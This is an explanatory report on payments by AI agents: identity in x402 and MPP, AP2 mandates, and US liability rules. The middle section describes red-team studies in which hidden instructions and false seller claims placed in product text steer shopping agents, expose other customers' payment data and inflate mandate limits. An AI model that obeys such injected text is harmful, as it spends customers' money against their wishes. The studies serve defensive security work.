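For the toolkits and Issuing for agents, the accountable party is usually a business that Stripe or PayPal has verified. If a travel company's agent books hotels with cards the company has issued, the company is the payer, even when a customer typed the request. The company may know who that customer is, but Stripe's identity check doesn't guarantee that it does.

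Link, by contrast, identifies the consumer but may not identify who built the agent. Stripe's *Authorize your agent with Link Agent Wallet* says that a company hosting an agent for other people has to apply to Stripe with the application's name and a description, and customers then see its name and logo when they connect. But Stripe's *Link Agent Wallet* says that payments by agents don't require a Stripe account, and an agent that hasn't registered appears under a generic name. That suits someone running an open-source agent such as OpenClaw on their own computer, because the person approving the purchase also controls the software. If a stranger wrote the agent, Link would have the name of the person who approved the payment, but perhaps not of anyone responsible for the software that chose what to buy.

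## Can an agent pay in stablecoins without naming a person?

With x402, Coinbase's protocol for stablecoin payments over the web, a seller can take money from an agent knowing only the buyer's blockchain address. Coinbase released it on 6 May 2025 for purchases too small for a card, such as a page of market data or one answer from an AI model. Opening an account with each seller would take more effort than such a purchase is worth. Reppel, Dalal and Kim (2025), in *Introducing x402*, call the result "economic autonomy for software", because an agent would no longer depend on a human's card, subscription or prepaid credits.

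The name x402 comes from 402, the web's status code for "Payment Required", just as 404 is the code for a page that can't be found. The 402 code had existed for decades without a standard way to state a price or pay it. Allen, Whiteside and colleagues, in *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*, report that sites using Cloudflare send the code to bots more than a billion times a day, often to no effect.

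### A one-cent payment

The specification for version 2 of x402 uses market data as its example, at a price of 10,000 units of USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by the company Circle. A million units make one dollar, so the price is one cent. The purchase goes like this:

1. The agent requests the data from the seller's server.
2. The server replies with the 402 code and its terms: the price, the token, the blockchain network, the seller's address and a time limit of 60 seconds.
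3. The agent's software signs an authorization to transfer one cent, attaches it and sends the request again.
4. The server passes the authorization to a facilitator, a service that checks and submits stablecoin payments on a seller's behalf.
5. The facilitator submits the authorization to the blockchain, where the program that runs USDC moves one cent from the agent's address to the seller's.
6. The server sends the data, along with a reference number for the transaction.

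Settlement takes about a second, according to Coinbase's *FAQ*. The facilitator pays the network's fee, so the agent needs no money besides its USDC.

These are the fields that the agent signs:

| Field | Value in the example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| From | An address beginning 0x857b | The wallet that pays |
| To | An address beginning 0x2096 | The wallet that receives the money |
| Value | 10000 | One cent |
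| Valid after | A time, in seconds | Stops anyone using the authorization early |
| Valid before | 65 seconds later | Makes it useless afterwards |
| Nonce | A long random number | Stops anyone using it twice |

None of them identifies the principal or the agent provider. The payer is identified only by an address, a code that anyone can create by generating a key pair. The facilitator doesn't establish who is behind the address. It checks that the signature is valid, that the address holds enough USDC, that the amount, timing and other details fit the seller's terms, and that a trial run of the transfer succeeds.

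The signature doesn't cover what was bought either. The web address of the data is in the same message but isn't one of the signed fields, so the blockchain shows that one wallet address paid another a cent, but not what for. x402 has an optional extension that lets the seller sign its offer and a receipt, which would give the buyer some evidence in a dispute. Another extension, Sign-In-With-X, proves only that the buyer controls a particular wallet, which the buyer can use to return to something it has already paid for.

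The specification leaves budgets to the buyer's software. If that software sets no limit, the agent can spend the wallet's entire balance. A $50 balance would cover 5,000 one-cent payments, or one $50 payment to a dishonest seller. Coinbase describes these payments as irreversible, so the buyer gets a refund only if the seller sends the money back. Human approval is also optional. In Cloudflare's demonstration, the agent asks the user before it pays, but Allen and colleagues show developers how to turn this off by changing one setting.

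Visa can expel an agent provider from its registry, but an agent can use x402 without permission from anyone, including the foundation that governs the protocol. Cloudflare and Coinbase set out to create the foundation, and in April 2026 Stripe joined them in forming it as a nonprofit, with 20 more companies as members, including Microsoft, Google and American Express, according to Bloomberg Government's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026). The timeline in OSS Korea's *x402 Open Payments. Open Governance* (2026) dates the foundation's operational launch to July.

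### Where a name can still enter

The x402 protocol leaves out the principal. A known person or company can still appear at several points between the money's source and its destination, but x402 doesn't require one at any point.

| Point | What it adds | Does the law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Buying USDC at an exchange | The exchange knows the buyer and the address that received the coins | Yes, in the United States and most large economies, if the coins come from an exchange |
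| Keeping USDC in a custodial wallet | The company that holds the keys knows its customer | Usually, for the company; nobody has to use such a wallet |
| Screening by the facilitator | Blocks addresses with known links to crime or sanctions, but gives no name | The law bans dealings with sanctioned parties but doesn't prescribe this check |
| Freezing by the stablecoin's issuer | Stops an address from moving its coins, but gives no name | Yes, when a lawful order demands it |
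| The seller's own terms | Whatever the seller asks for | Only for some goods and services |

The exchange is the most useful of these to an investigator. An American exchange must register as a money services business and verify its customers' identities. When a customer buys $50 of USDC and sends it to an agent's address, the exchange can link that address to the customer's name. Transfers on a blockchain are public, so an investigator can trace coins back through several addresses to an exchange. The evidence weakens with each step because the coins may have changed hands. An agent that receives its USDC from other users may never deal with an exchange.

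Coinbase runs the best-known facilitator. Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator* describes two kinds of screening: a check against US sanctions, and a "Know Your Transaction" check for other high-risk addresses. The second check examines addresses, not the people behind them as KYC does. An address that an agent created this morning has no history, so it would probably pass if its money came from a source that raised no suspicion. A seller can also choose another facilitator or do the facilitator's work itself. Coinbase acknowledges that several community facilitators operate on the Polygon blockchain, and presents its screening as an advantage over them.

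Changing facilitators doesn't prevent a freeze, because the token's issuer controls freezing. Circle, which issues USDC, can block an address from sending or receiving it. In August 2022 it blocked addresses that the US Treasury had sanctioned for their links to Tornado Cash, a service that disguised where crypto came from. The GENIUS Act, the American stablecoin law of July 2025, requires issuers to be able to block and freeze tokens, and takes effect by January 2027. Circle's power covers nearly all the value moved on x402, 99.6% of which was in USDC according to *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs.

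Freezing an address is a strong remedy, but it is slow because somebody has to notice the harm, find the address and persuade Circle or a court to act. An agent can create a new address in a fraction of a second. The coins at the old address stay frozen, but any the agent has already moved are out of reach unless Circle also freezes the address they went to. Probably nobody would go to this trouble over a wallet holding $3.

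A seller could refuse to quote a price until an agent presents a KYAPay credential, in which an issuer vouches for the verified person or organisation behind the agent. World, an identity project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, has released a kit that attaches proof of a human to an agent's x402 wallet, according to DeFiprime's *Stripe's MPP vs. x402*. World designed its proofs to show that some human is behind an account without revealing which one, so the kit would help a seller keep out swarms of bots but would not identify a person to sue.

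Cloudflare has proposed a "deferred" version, described by Allen and colleagues, that brings accounts back. The agent signs its request with a Web Bot Auth key, and the seller adds the price to the account linked to that key. The seller can include a link to its terms in the offer and collect the money later, in stablecoins or by ordinary payment methods. In a related Cloudflare trial, bots that read websites already pay this way, with one charge a day to a connected card or bank account. This is much more like a company's monthly bill than digital cash, and the company behind the bot is easy to find.

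Sellers are often easier to identify than buyers. According to Stablecoin Insider, all Coinbase business customers have been able to accept USDC from agents since 23 July 2026. An investigator can use a dishonest seller's Coinbase account to help identify the seller, even if the agent that paid has no account anywhere.

### A Coinbase account, or a key of the agent's own

Coinbase offers several kinds of wallet for agents, and it knows more about the person behind some than others. AgentKit, a toolkit from 2024, lets developers give an agent a wallet. For x402 payments, Coinbase's *x402 in the CDP SDK* describes wallets that Coinbase manages, so developers have no private keys to store. But Coinbase's FAQ recommends a "non-custodial" wallet for the same job. The label matters because companies that hold customers' money usually face stricter identity rules than companies that only supply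 software. Either way, developers who use Coinbase's service need credentials from Coinbase, which an investigator could use as a starting point. The developer may know much more than Coinbase about who is using the agent.

Agentic Wallets, which followed in February 2026, combine self-custody with spending controls, according to Value The Markets' *Coinbase Launches Agentic.Market to Enhance Machine-to-Machine Payments*. These controls can protect a user from their agent's mistakes, but they don't identify the user to a seller.

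Coinbase for Agents, launched on 11 June 2026, has the clearest link to a person. The user connects an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT to an existing Coinbase account, and the agent can then trade crypto with the user's money. Coinbase has already identified the account holder and applies its usual transaction monitoring to the agent's activity. The agent can work in the main account or in an isolated portfolio, where it can't see the user's other holdings.

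Accounts of the launch differ on how much control users had. According to SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026), users set spending limits when they connect an agent, but both that article and Coinbase's own announcement list exact rules on trade size and spending as coming soon. x402 payments weren't available yet either. The safest arrangement at launch was therefore probably an isolated portfolio containing only what the user could afford to lose. The Block's *Coinbase for Agents sets up dedicated accounts for AI bots to trade* reports that Coinbase designed the safety features partly in case an AI "goes rogue".

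An agent can fill a self-held wallet from its own earnings without an exchange or custodial wallet company identifying anyone. Suppose an agent's software creates a key pair and offers weather summaries for one cent each. To charge for them through x402, it has to state a price and an address, and the address can be its own. After 10,000 sales it has $100, which it can spend with other x402 sellers, including sellers of computing. Reppel and colleagues list Hyperbolic, which lets agents pay each time they run an AI model on its chips, among the protocol's early partners.

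A payment could still involve a company, depending on the facilitator. Coinbase's requires a developer key, and therefore a relationship with Coinbase. It gives each seller 1,000 free transactions a month and then charges a tenth of a cent each, so 10,000 sales in a month would cost $9. An agent that wanted to avoid that relationship would have to find a facilitator that asks for less, or run its own and pay the blockchain's fees.

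Most wallets like this probably have an owner who wrote the software or started it running, and who may have kept a copy of the key, but the payment doesn't include the owner's name. Whether an AI without an owner could support itself with such a wallet depends on much more than payments. But this is the only arrangement so far in which money can go from buyer to seller without anybody passing an identity check, as Armstrong's argument for crypto wallets requires.

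### Adding a mandate to a stablecoin payment

Google's AP2 can supply some of what x402 leaves out. DeFiprime cites a Coinbase developer post about combining the two protocols. In the accompanying demonstration, from the innovation lab of the American retailer Lowe's, an agent found, researched and bought products.

The payment mandate then records the customer's permission, and the x402 authorization moves the money. For the market data, a customer might approve up to 500 one-cent payments to one seller, $5 in total. A seller that receives the mandate can check each payment against it.

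The blockchain doesn't enforce the mandate, however. A facilitator that makes only the checks in the x402 specification would settle a payment with no mandate, or the 501st payment under this one, so someone else has to refuse it. With a custodial wallet, the company that holds the key can refuse to sign. With a self-held wallet, the agent's own software signs the transfer, so the customer depends on sellers to require a mandate. An agent that has gone wrong could pay a seller that doesn't require one.

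Even a mandate that names only the agent provider is much better than a wallet address, because a court can order the provider to hand over its records.

### The Machine Payments Protocol

Stripe and Tempo, a blockchain start-up that Stripe incubated with the investment firm Paradigm, launched a competing protocol, the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), on 18 March 2026. MPP works with both ordinary money and crypto, according to Weiss's *Stripe-backed crypto startup Tempo releases AI payments protocol, launches blockchain* (2026).

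An MPP purchase works much as it does with x402, except that the server can offer several ways to pay. MPP's *Protocol overview* lists two as ready for real use: stablecoins on Tempo's blockchain and cards through Stripe.

Whether anyone knows who is paying depends on the payment method the agent picks. If it pays by card, the issuer has a named customer, as with any card payment. If it pays in stablecoins, the field for the payer's identity may contain only a blockchain address. MPP allows other identifiers in that field, such as an account number, but its own stablecoin example uses an address. Two agents could therefore buy the same data from the same server, and only the one that paid by card would be traceable to a person.

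MPP ties the payment more closely to the purchase than x402 does. If an agent sends an order form, the server can include a digest of it with the price, and the agent must pay for exactly that order. In x402, whether the payment is tied to the order depends on the payment type and on optional extensions. According to MPP's documentation, a malicious server could describe one price in words and request another in the payment data, so the agent's software has to check the amount and the recipient.

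Both protocols let an agent make many small payments without settling each one separately. In an MPP session, the agent deposits money in advance and spends it through signed vouchers, which Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines also uses. x402 has added a similar method on some networks. Coinbase's facilitator can claim thousands of these payments in a single blockchain transaction, so its fee of a tenth of a cent becomes negligible.

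MPP's own website recommends it over x402 for most purposes, but the two are compatible. Stripe, which co-developed MPP, also helped form the foundation that governs x402. Because one server can accept both protocols, a seller that adds MPP to reach customers with cards may keep accepting payments from unidentified wallets.

### How much of the traffic comes from agents?

In April 2026 Coinbase opened Agentic.Market, a directory of services that agents can buy. Reports of the launch put x402's total at 165 million transactions worth about $50 million, an average of about 30 cents each. Value The Markets gives the number of agents as 480,000, while *Coinbase Expands x402 With AI Agent App Store* (2026) gives about 69,000 "active" ones, which may leave out agents that had stopped buying. Neither figure is a count of people or companies, since one developer can run many agents.

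Coinbase reports a narrower figure in its documentation. Its facilitator has processed more than 100 million transactions worth $28 million on two blockchains, Solana and Coinbase's own Base. The average is again just under 30 cents.

Other totals are inconsistent. According to the announcement of x402 version 2, the protocol had handled more than 100 million payments after only about six months of use. Payment Expert (2026) also reported more than 100 million in May, alongside Coinbase's first-quarter results. Armstrong gave a total of 160 million in June, according to The Defiant, which is lower than the April total. The OSS Korea slides and Vaughn's Forkast article both give 75.41 million transactions in 30 days, so at least one of them may have used an old snapshot.

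Much of this traffic isn't trade. The data company Artemis looks for wallets that pay themselves and for sellers that send the money back so the same coins can be spent again, which makes a service look busier than it is. According to CryptoRank, Artemis found in December 2025 that such activity made up about 48% of transactions and 81% of the value. Four Pillars gives an average of 64% of transactions for the three months to 7 February 2026, with a one-day peak of 90%. Artemis keeps the details of its method secret so that projects can't evade it, which also prevents outsiders from checking it.

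Hodge's analysis for TRM, published on 9 September 2026, gives more detail about its method. TRM found 198.9 million settlements worth $52.7 million since May 2025, made through the facilitators it knew of on three blockchains. It then excluded addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left $25.62 million.

Hodge then tried to separate agents from ordinary scripts, which leave identical records. The looser test counted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. They accounted for 7.5% of the remaining value, or roughly $1.9 million over 16 months. The stricter test also required payers to have kept this up for months, and to have either joined a public register of agents or paid more than one seller. Those payers accounted for 0.6%, or roughly $150,000.

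Both tests probably miss some agents. Hodge acknowledges that an agent that buys the same data at the same price every hour looks like a script, and TRM would not see payments through a facilitator it didn't know about. Even if the true figure were several times higher, agents would still account for a small part of x402's headline total.

TRM also couldn't tell who was behind the payments that passed. Owners can declare their agents on a public register, but most don't, and nobody verifies the declarations. TRM sells monitoring tools, so it has an interest in pointing out gaps, but one gap it describes follows directly from the size of the payments. A one-cent purchase will never trigger a bank's alarm for large transfers, and an alarm for unusually frequent payments would go off almost constantly.

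## What happens when the agent is deceived or makes a mistake?

A valid signature on a mandate shows that nobody has changed the limits or the cart since signing, but not that the customer wanted the items, because an AI model chose them before anyone signed. Suppose the seller of the $60 lamp tricks the agent into rejecting an equally good one for $45. The shop signs an accurate cart, the price is within the limit and every check succeeds, but the customer has paid $15 too much.

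The best-known way to trick an agent is prompt injection, placing text where an AI model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. A seller could put such text in a product description, which a shopping agent has to read.

### AP2's own list of threats

The security section of AP2's documentation assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so AP2 treats every AI model as a possible attacker and focuses on limiting the damage.

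| Threat | Remedy | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a payment mandate to pay for a different cart | The mandate contains the hash of the approved cart | The merchant and the payment processor, which must check it |
| An agent requests a payment that the customer didn't approve | The payment mandate carries a signature and limits | The credential provider and the payment processor, which must check them |
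| A thief steals the payment token | The token is tied to one transaction, and nobody gets it without a valid payment mandate | The credential provider, which must check the mandate first |
| Prompt injection leads the agent to a bad product | The merchant signs its offer, and the limits cap the loss | The verifiers, which must check whatever limits the mandate contains |
| An agent uses one open mandate for several purchases | The agent must wait for a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed | The agent itself; payment companies may refuse a second attempt but don't have to |

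AP2 deals well with swapped carts, altered payments and stolen tokens because ordinary software at other companies checks for them, and a deceived agent can't influence that software.

The remedy for repeated purchases is much weaker. Read literally, the documentation relies on the "non-deterministic portion" of the shopping agent not to sign overlapping mandates. That portion is the AI model, which the same document says not to trust. The wording may be a mistake, because AP2 also requires agents to protect the receipts from their own AI model. That requirement makes most sense if ordinary software reads the receipts.

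AP2 argues that when an agent chooses a bad product, checking the purchase against the limits keeps the worst case "strictly bounded". This is true only if someone has set limits that match what the customer wanted.

### The red-team study of version 0.1

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a working AP2 shopping agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and attacked it with prompt injection. In every trial, the agent had to find a new pair of basketball shoes for outdoor use. In ten trials without an attack, it never put an irrelevant product first. When a product description contained a hidden instruction, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the choice clearly contradicted the shopper's request.

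In another ten trials, a malicious user tried to talk the agent into revealing other customers' data. The agent revealed it twice and made a partial attempt three more times. With so few trials, the true exposure rate could plausibly range from about 6% to 51%, but the ranking result is too consistent to be chance.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of AP2 version 0.2, reports that the study tested version 0.1. The newer version adds defences against reusing a mandate and lets customers set limits before they leave the agent to shop. Neither change addresses text that misleads the agent before anyone signs. Version 0.2 helps customers who know which shoes they want, because they can name that pair in an open mandate, but those who ask only for "basketball shoes" still depend on the agent to choose.

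### Misleading an agent with a false fact

In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) attacked the sample shopping agent that AP2 version 0.2 provides for customers who are present. In their tests, the customer was honest and a dishonest merchant supplied misleading text.

Two of their attacks give the agent an instruction. One, to look up another person's saved payment methods, succeeded in 90% of 50 scenarios. The other, to tamper with the cart, succeeded in 56% of 50. Both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the sample agent's default model. The researchers reworded these attacks over three rounds, and the success rate of the lookup attack rose from 32% to 60% to 90%. The final figures therefore show what an attacker can achieve after repeated attempts.

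The lookup attack works outside the mandates because an agent asks the credential provider for payment methods before there is a cart, so there is no mandate to check the request against. The victim never set a limit or used the agent for this purchase. The damage in the test was modest, since the agent obtained only a label, such as a card's last four digits, and not the full number. An ordinary access check at the credential provider would stop the leak. Google accepted the report as a moderate-severity bug, but the attack still worked when the researchers wrote their paper.

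In their third attack, the merchant makes a false claim about the products, for instance that the cheaper one has been discontinued and replaced by a more expensive one. The attack contains no instruction. It changed the agent's choice in 73.3% of 90 scenarios on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the successor to the default model, and in 23.3% on the older model.

A more capable model isn't necessarily safer. All 17 Google models in the test fell for the false claim at least 23.3% of the time, and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 67.1% of the time. The rate was 41.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5 typically declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand, checked with the merchant whether the cheaper product was available, or suggested a third option. Models can therefore learn to resist this attack, but a customer can't tell from a model's price or general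 ability whether it does.

Louck and colleagues also tried the false claims on Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the most effective one into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant found the same sentence on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials. It never did so in 12 trials with the claim removed from the page. The samples are small, and the assistant only recommended products and didn't buy them. But real shopping agents also read sellers' claims on web pages.

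A human assistant might believe a false claim about stock too, so this is partly ordinary false advertising. But a dishonest seller can test wordings on a popular agent until one works, then use that wording on every customer who shops with that agent.

### Which manipulations the limits catch

AP2's sample agent for customers who are present sets no limits in its mandates. The customer is supposed to approve the final cart, so this gap is less serious than Louck and colleagues suggest. The sample agent for absent customers sets a maximum amount and a list of allowed payees. The researchers ran AP2's own checks for those two limits on successful manipulations collected from 27 models.

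| Manipulation | Successful cases | Effect of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the payment to a different payee | 634 | The payee list rejected all of them |
| Raising the price from $349 to about $401 | 534 | A maximum set at the original price rejected all of them |
| Adding an unrequested item without raising the displayed total | 597 | The maximum amount let all of them through |
| Steering the agent to a more expensive product | 567 | A tight maximum rejected all of them; a generous one would not |

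The product list in an open checkout mandate should rule out unrequested items, but only the merchant checks it. A dishonest merchant would be checking its own cart, so the list may help the customer only as evidence in a dispute.

Visa's comparisons wouldn't catch the steering either, because a charge for the $60 lamp matches what the customer approved.

### Poor choices without an attacker

An agent can also waste money when nobody is trying to deceive it. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe a simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, where customers' AI agents search for businesses, question the businesses' own AI agents, and pay. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular dish from a Mexican restaurant with outdoor seating. The researchers score each order with this formula:

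customer's gain = value × fit − price

The value is twice the average price of the items. Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If the dish costs $10 on average, its value is $20. Paying $9 for it is a gain of $11 if the restaurant has the required outdoor seating and a loss of $9 if it doesn't.

When the agents received only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. In a more realistic test, the agents wrote their own searches, and they made worse choices when they saw more results. When the number of results rose from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it could probably do better with more.

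Most models contacted only a small share of the businesses they found. All of them strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. A seller could exploit this bias without making false claims. The smaller open model Qwen3-14b had more basic problems, which in the seven runs the researchers examined by hand included stopping before paying and buying far too much with no apparent criteria.

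These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may choose better. A budget would stop the excessive buying but not the order without outdoor seating. AP2's defined limits don't cover outdoor seating or closeness to a concert stage.

### Gaps in the protocols themselves

Even an agent that chooses well relies on the payment protocol to connect the approval, the payment and the delivery. In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in x402, MPP, AP2 and the Agentic Commerce Protocol. They used Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for a sequence of events that breaks a stated rule. They assumed that the agent might send any message the protocol allows, including ones its user wouldn't want.

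Of the 86 cases, 46 reproduced known problems or calibrated the method, and 40 revealed inconsistencies that nobody had documented. One case concerns x402 payments on the Cardano blockchain. The specification recommends that sellers wait until the blockchain confirms a payment, but it lets them deliver while the payment is still in the queue. If the network then drops the payment, the seller has delivered the data without being paid. When the researchers changed the model so that sellers had to wait, the problem disappeared and normal purchases still worked.

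The 40 inconsistencies come from models of the written specifications, and not every one is a way to steal money. A company's own software may add checks that the specification leaves out. But the researchers supported ten representative findings with tests outside the mathematical models, including some on real implementations.

x402 has had other critics. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) concludes that the protocol is "not yet fully secure by construction". *Hardening x402* (2026) raises a privacy problem. Each payment request includes a web address, a description and a reason, which the seller and the facilitator can read and which the protocol doesn't screen for personal details. A careless agent could put its user's name or email address there, and so identify a person whom the payment itself would have left anonymous.

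### Do limits contain the damage?

The usual reply to these attacks is that even a deceived agent can't spend more than the customer allowed. This is a good answer for a single narrow mandate, such as the $200 one for the gold sneakers.

The same limit does little to restrain a dishonest seller, because it applies to each customer separately. A lamp seller that gains $15 from each of 10,000 misled agents makes $150,000. No mandate would show anything wrong, and most customers would have a working lamp and no reason to complain.

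Small payments are even harder to police. Suppose a mandate allows 500 payments of up to five cents each for market data that normally costs one cent. A seller that persuades the agent to pay five cents every time collects $25 instead of $5. A total budget of $5 would stop this after 100 payments, but only if someone tracks the running total.

An attacker may also be able to raise the limit before the customer approves it. Aviv and colleagues demonstrate this on a test system, which they built because they found no complete public AP2 deployment. A customer asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The merchant claims in its terms that the purchase may need a somewhat higher limit, and its pricing tool supplies a range of up to $80 with no named payee. A second AI agent is supposed to notice the difference from the customer's request, but an update has loosened its instructions, so it raises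 no warning. The customer approves a mandate for up to $80 payable to anyone, and the merchant charges $80 for the same camera, which AP2 allows because the charge is within the approved limit.

The researchers recommend that the trusted surface show the exact maximum, point out when the mandate names no payee, and reject any maximum higher than the one the customer set. For that last check, the customer probably has to enter the maximum directly on the trusted surface, since a deceived agent could change it while relaying it.

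Their analysis lists 48 threats and rates eight as high risk in at least one AP2 setup. The ratings rest partly on the researchers' judgement. In one demonstration, which bears on accountability as well as loss, several companies share a set of tools, and a rival merchant gets the credential provider to act on its behalf. The records then show only the shared platform, so an investigator can't tell from them which company made the request.

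### Approving without reading

Many of these remedies ultimately rely on a person to check what is on a screen. Louck and colleagues propose asking the customer to confirm whenever the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest one that meets the request. This rule flagged all 68 successful false-claim attacks they tested it on. Checks that only compared the cart with the shop's listing caught none of them, because the two matched.

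The rule can also interrupt customers unnecessarily. The researchers also tried it on 24 harmless requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice. It triggered a confirmation request in all 16 cases where the customer had given no budget, and in none of the eight where the customer had given one. Everyday shopping would probably produce fewer interruptions, since the researchers chose these requests to test the rule's weak point.

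They recommend stating a budget to avoid the questions, but they play down a drawback. Under the rule, a budget counts as permission to spend up to that amount. If a customer allows $100 for a lamp, a seller can steer the agent from the $45 lamp to the $60 one and the customer will get no warning. A tight budget avoids this, but a customer who doesn't know what lamps cost may not be able to set one.

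Customers who get too many requests may start approving them automatically, a problem known as approval fatigue. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that their rule fails if this happens. Their study had no human participants, and the camera demonstration assumes that the customer approves, so neither measures how often people would notice a problem.

Link's wallet and ChatGPT Wallet ask for approval of every purchase, which is manageable for occasional purchases but would be much harder for someone whose agent makes dozens a day. Approving a budget in advance reduces the number of requests, but each approval covers more money and more decisions that the customer will never see. Requiring a fingerprint doesn't solve this, because customers can touch the phone without reading the screen. With Link, a deceived agent may have written the explanation that the customer is supposed to check.

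## Who bears the loss when an agent spends wrongly?

A customer who approves a mandate without reading it may still have to pay for whatever the agent buys under it. Card tokens and mandates record whose money the agent spent, so the customer can be traced. Whether the customer is also liable, meaning legally bound to bear the loss, depends on payment law, contracts and the card networks' rules. Neither traceability nor liability means that the customer controlled the purchase. Wagman (2026) makes the same distinction in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*: "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." For example, if a hidden instruction on a web page changes what an agent buys, the customer may be traceable and liable without ever having seen the instruction.

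When an agent spends wrongly, the loss can fall on the customer, the seller, the banks or the agent provider, but not on the agent itself. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) notes that nobody can hold an agent legally responsible under existing US law.

Suppose a user allows an agent to spend up to $200 on a particular pair of running shoes. The agent reads a false claim on a web page that the maker has discontinued them, and pays $190 for a different pair from a seller with a bad record. The charge is within the limit and every signature is valid.

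### A contract that no human read

In the United States, the user probably couldn't get out of paying for these shoes by arguing that no human agreed to buy them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, covers "electronic agents", which are programs that act for a person without a human reviewing each step. Under the Act, two such programs can form a binding contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing. The federal E-Sign Act, which also applies in New York, upholds these contracts too, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

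The drafters regarded an electronic agent, despite its name, as a tool of whoever uses it. In their official comment, they assumed that these programs would stay within preset instructions. They also recognized that autonomous ones might appear, and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

The Act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent gave them no chance to correct the error. For example, someone who types 10 instead of 1 at an automated checkout may be able to cancel the order. The provision doesn't obviously help someone whose own agent made the mistake.

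If the seller wrote the false claim, the user could try to cancel the contract for misrepresentation. But a lawsuit would cost far more than $190, so most people would complain to their bank.

### Paying by debit card

In the United States, Regulation E covers debit card payments and other electronic transfers from a consumer's account. According to Chargeflow's guide *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. Chargeflow helps merchants fight disputed charges.

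Liability changes when a consumer hands over the means of payment. Regulation E calls this means an access device, which Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* quotes as a "card, code, or other means of access" to an account. If a consumer gives a card and PIN to a relative who then spends more than agreed, the consumer is fully liable until they tell the bank that the relative no longer has permission. The bank cannot know what the two of them agreed, so the rule leaves the risk with the consumer, who chose to trust the relative.

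The law firm Goodwin applies the same rule to software. According to its *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law presumes that a transfer is authorized if the consumer supplied credentials so that an agent could pay, even if the agent did something the consumer never intended. On that view, the user bears the $190 loss under Regulation E. Chargeflow considers it an open question whether an AI agent counts as a person to whom someone has given a card. In November 2026 it found no guidance on AI agents from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation E. An agentic token adds another uncertainty because the user approves a substitute number instead of handing over the card, though a bank would probably argue that this makes no difference.

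The answer matters more when the agent exceeds its limit, for example by paying $260. If the rule about relatives applies to software, the user is liable for all $260. If it doesn't, the agent had no actual authority for the payment, and the user's liability is normally no more than $50 after a prompt report. That cap rises to $500 if the user waits more than two business days after learning that the card or code was lost or stolen. If the user doesn't report the problem within 60 days of the bank statement, there is no cap on liability for later transfers. A bank can charge the user for any of this only if it has made the required disclosures, according to eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*.

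### Paying by credit card

Regulation Z, the rule for credit cards, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. But it defines authority more broadly, to include implied and apparent authority. A person has apparent authority when the principal's conduct reasonably leads others to believe that the person has permission. Goodwin considers this broad enough to cover an agent that oversteps its instructions, so the user might be liable even for the $260 purchase.

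Signed mandates could weaken that argument. If a shop has checked a mandate that lists the acceptable shoes, it can hardly claim to have believed that the agent could buy any pair. A shop that receives only a card number sees no such limits.

Users who pay by credit card can also dispute a purchase they authorized. Regulation Z lets consumers dispute a charge for goods they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. They must notify the issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge, and the issuer has at most 90 days to resolve the complaint. The user has a stronger case if the seller described cheap shoes as leather, because it did not deliver what it promised. The case is weaker if the seller lied only about the availability of another pair and then sent the shoes ordered, and the user would do better to refuse or return them.

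Consumers have more protection here than companies. For commercial payment orders and wire transfers, the bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure in advance. According to Goodwin, if the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorized it. A company therefore takes a considerable risk if its agent can complete that procedure by itself.

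### Chargebacks and the networks' rules for agents

A chargeback reverses a card payment. The cardholder complains to the bank that issued the card, which assigns the complaint a reason code, credits the cardholder and reclaims the money from the merchant's bank. The merchant's bank then takes it from the merchant. The merchant can send evidence to contest the chargeback, and if the two banks still disagree, the card network decides.

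These rights come from the networks' own rules, so they can help where Regulation E doesn't. Someone who paid by debit card can also ask for a chargeback on the grounds that the shoes didn't match their description. But according to TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, neither Visa's nor Mastercard's public dispute guides contain a reason code for agents' purchases, including those where the agent misunderstood its instructions, or a place in the dispute file for what the mandate allowed.

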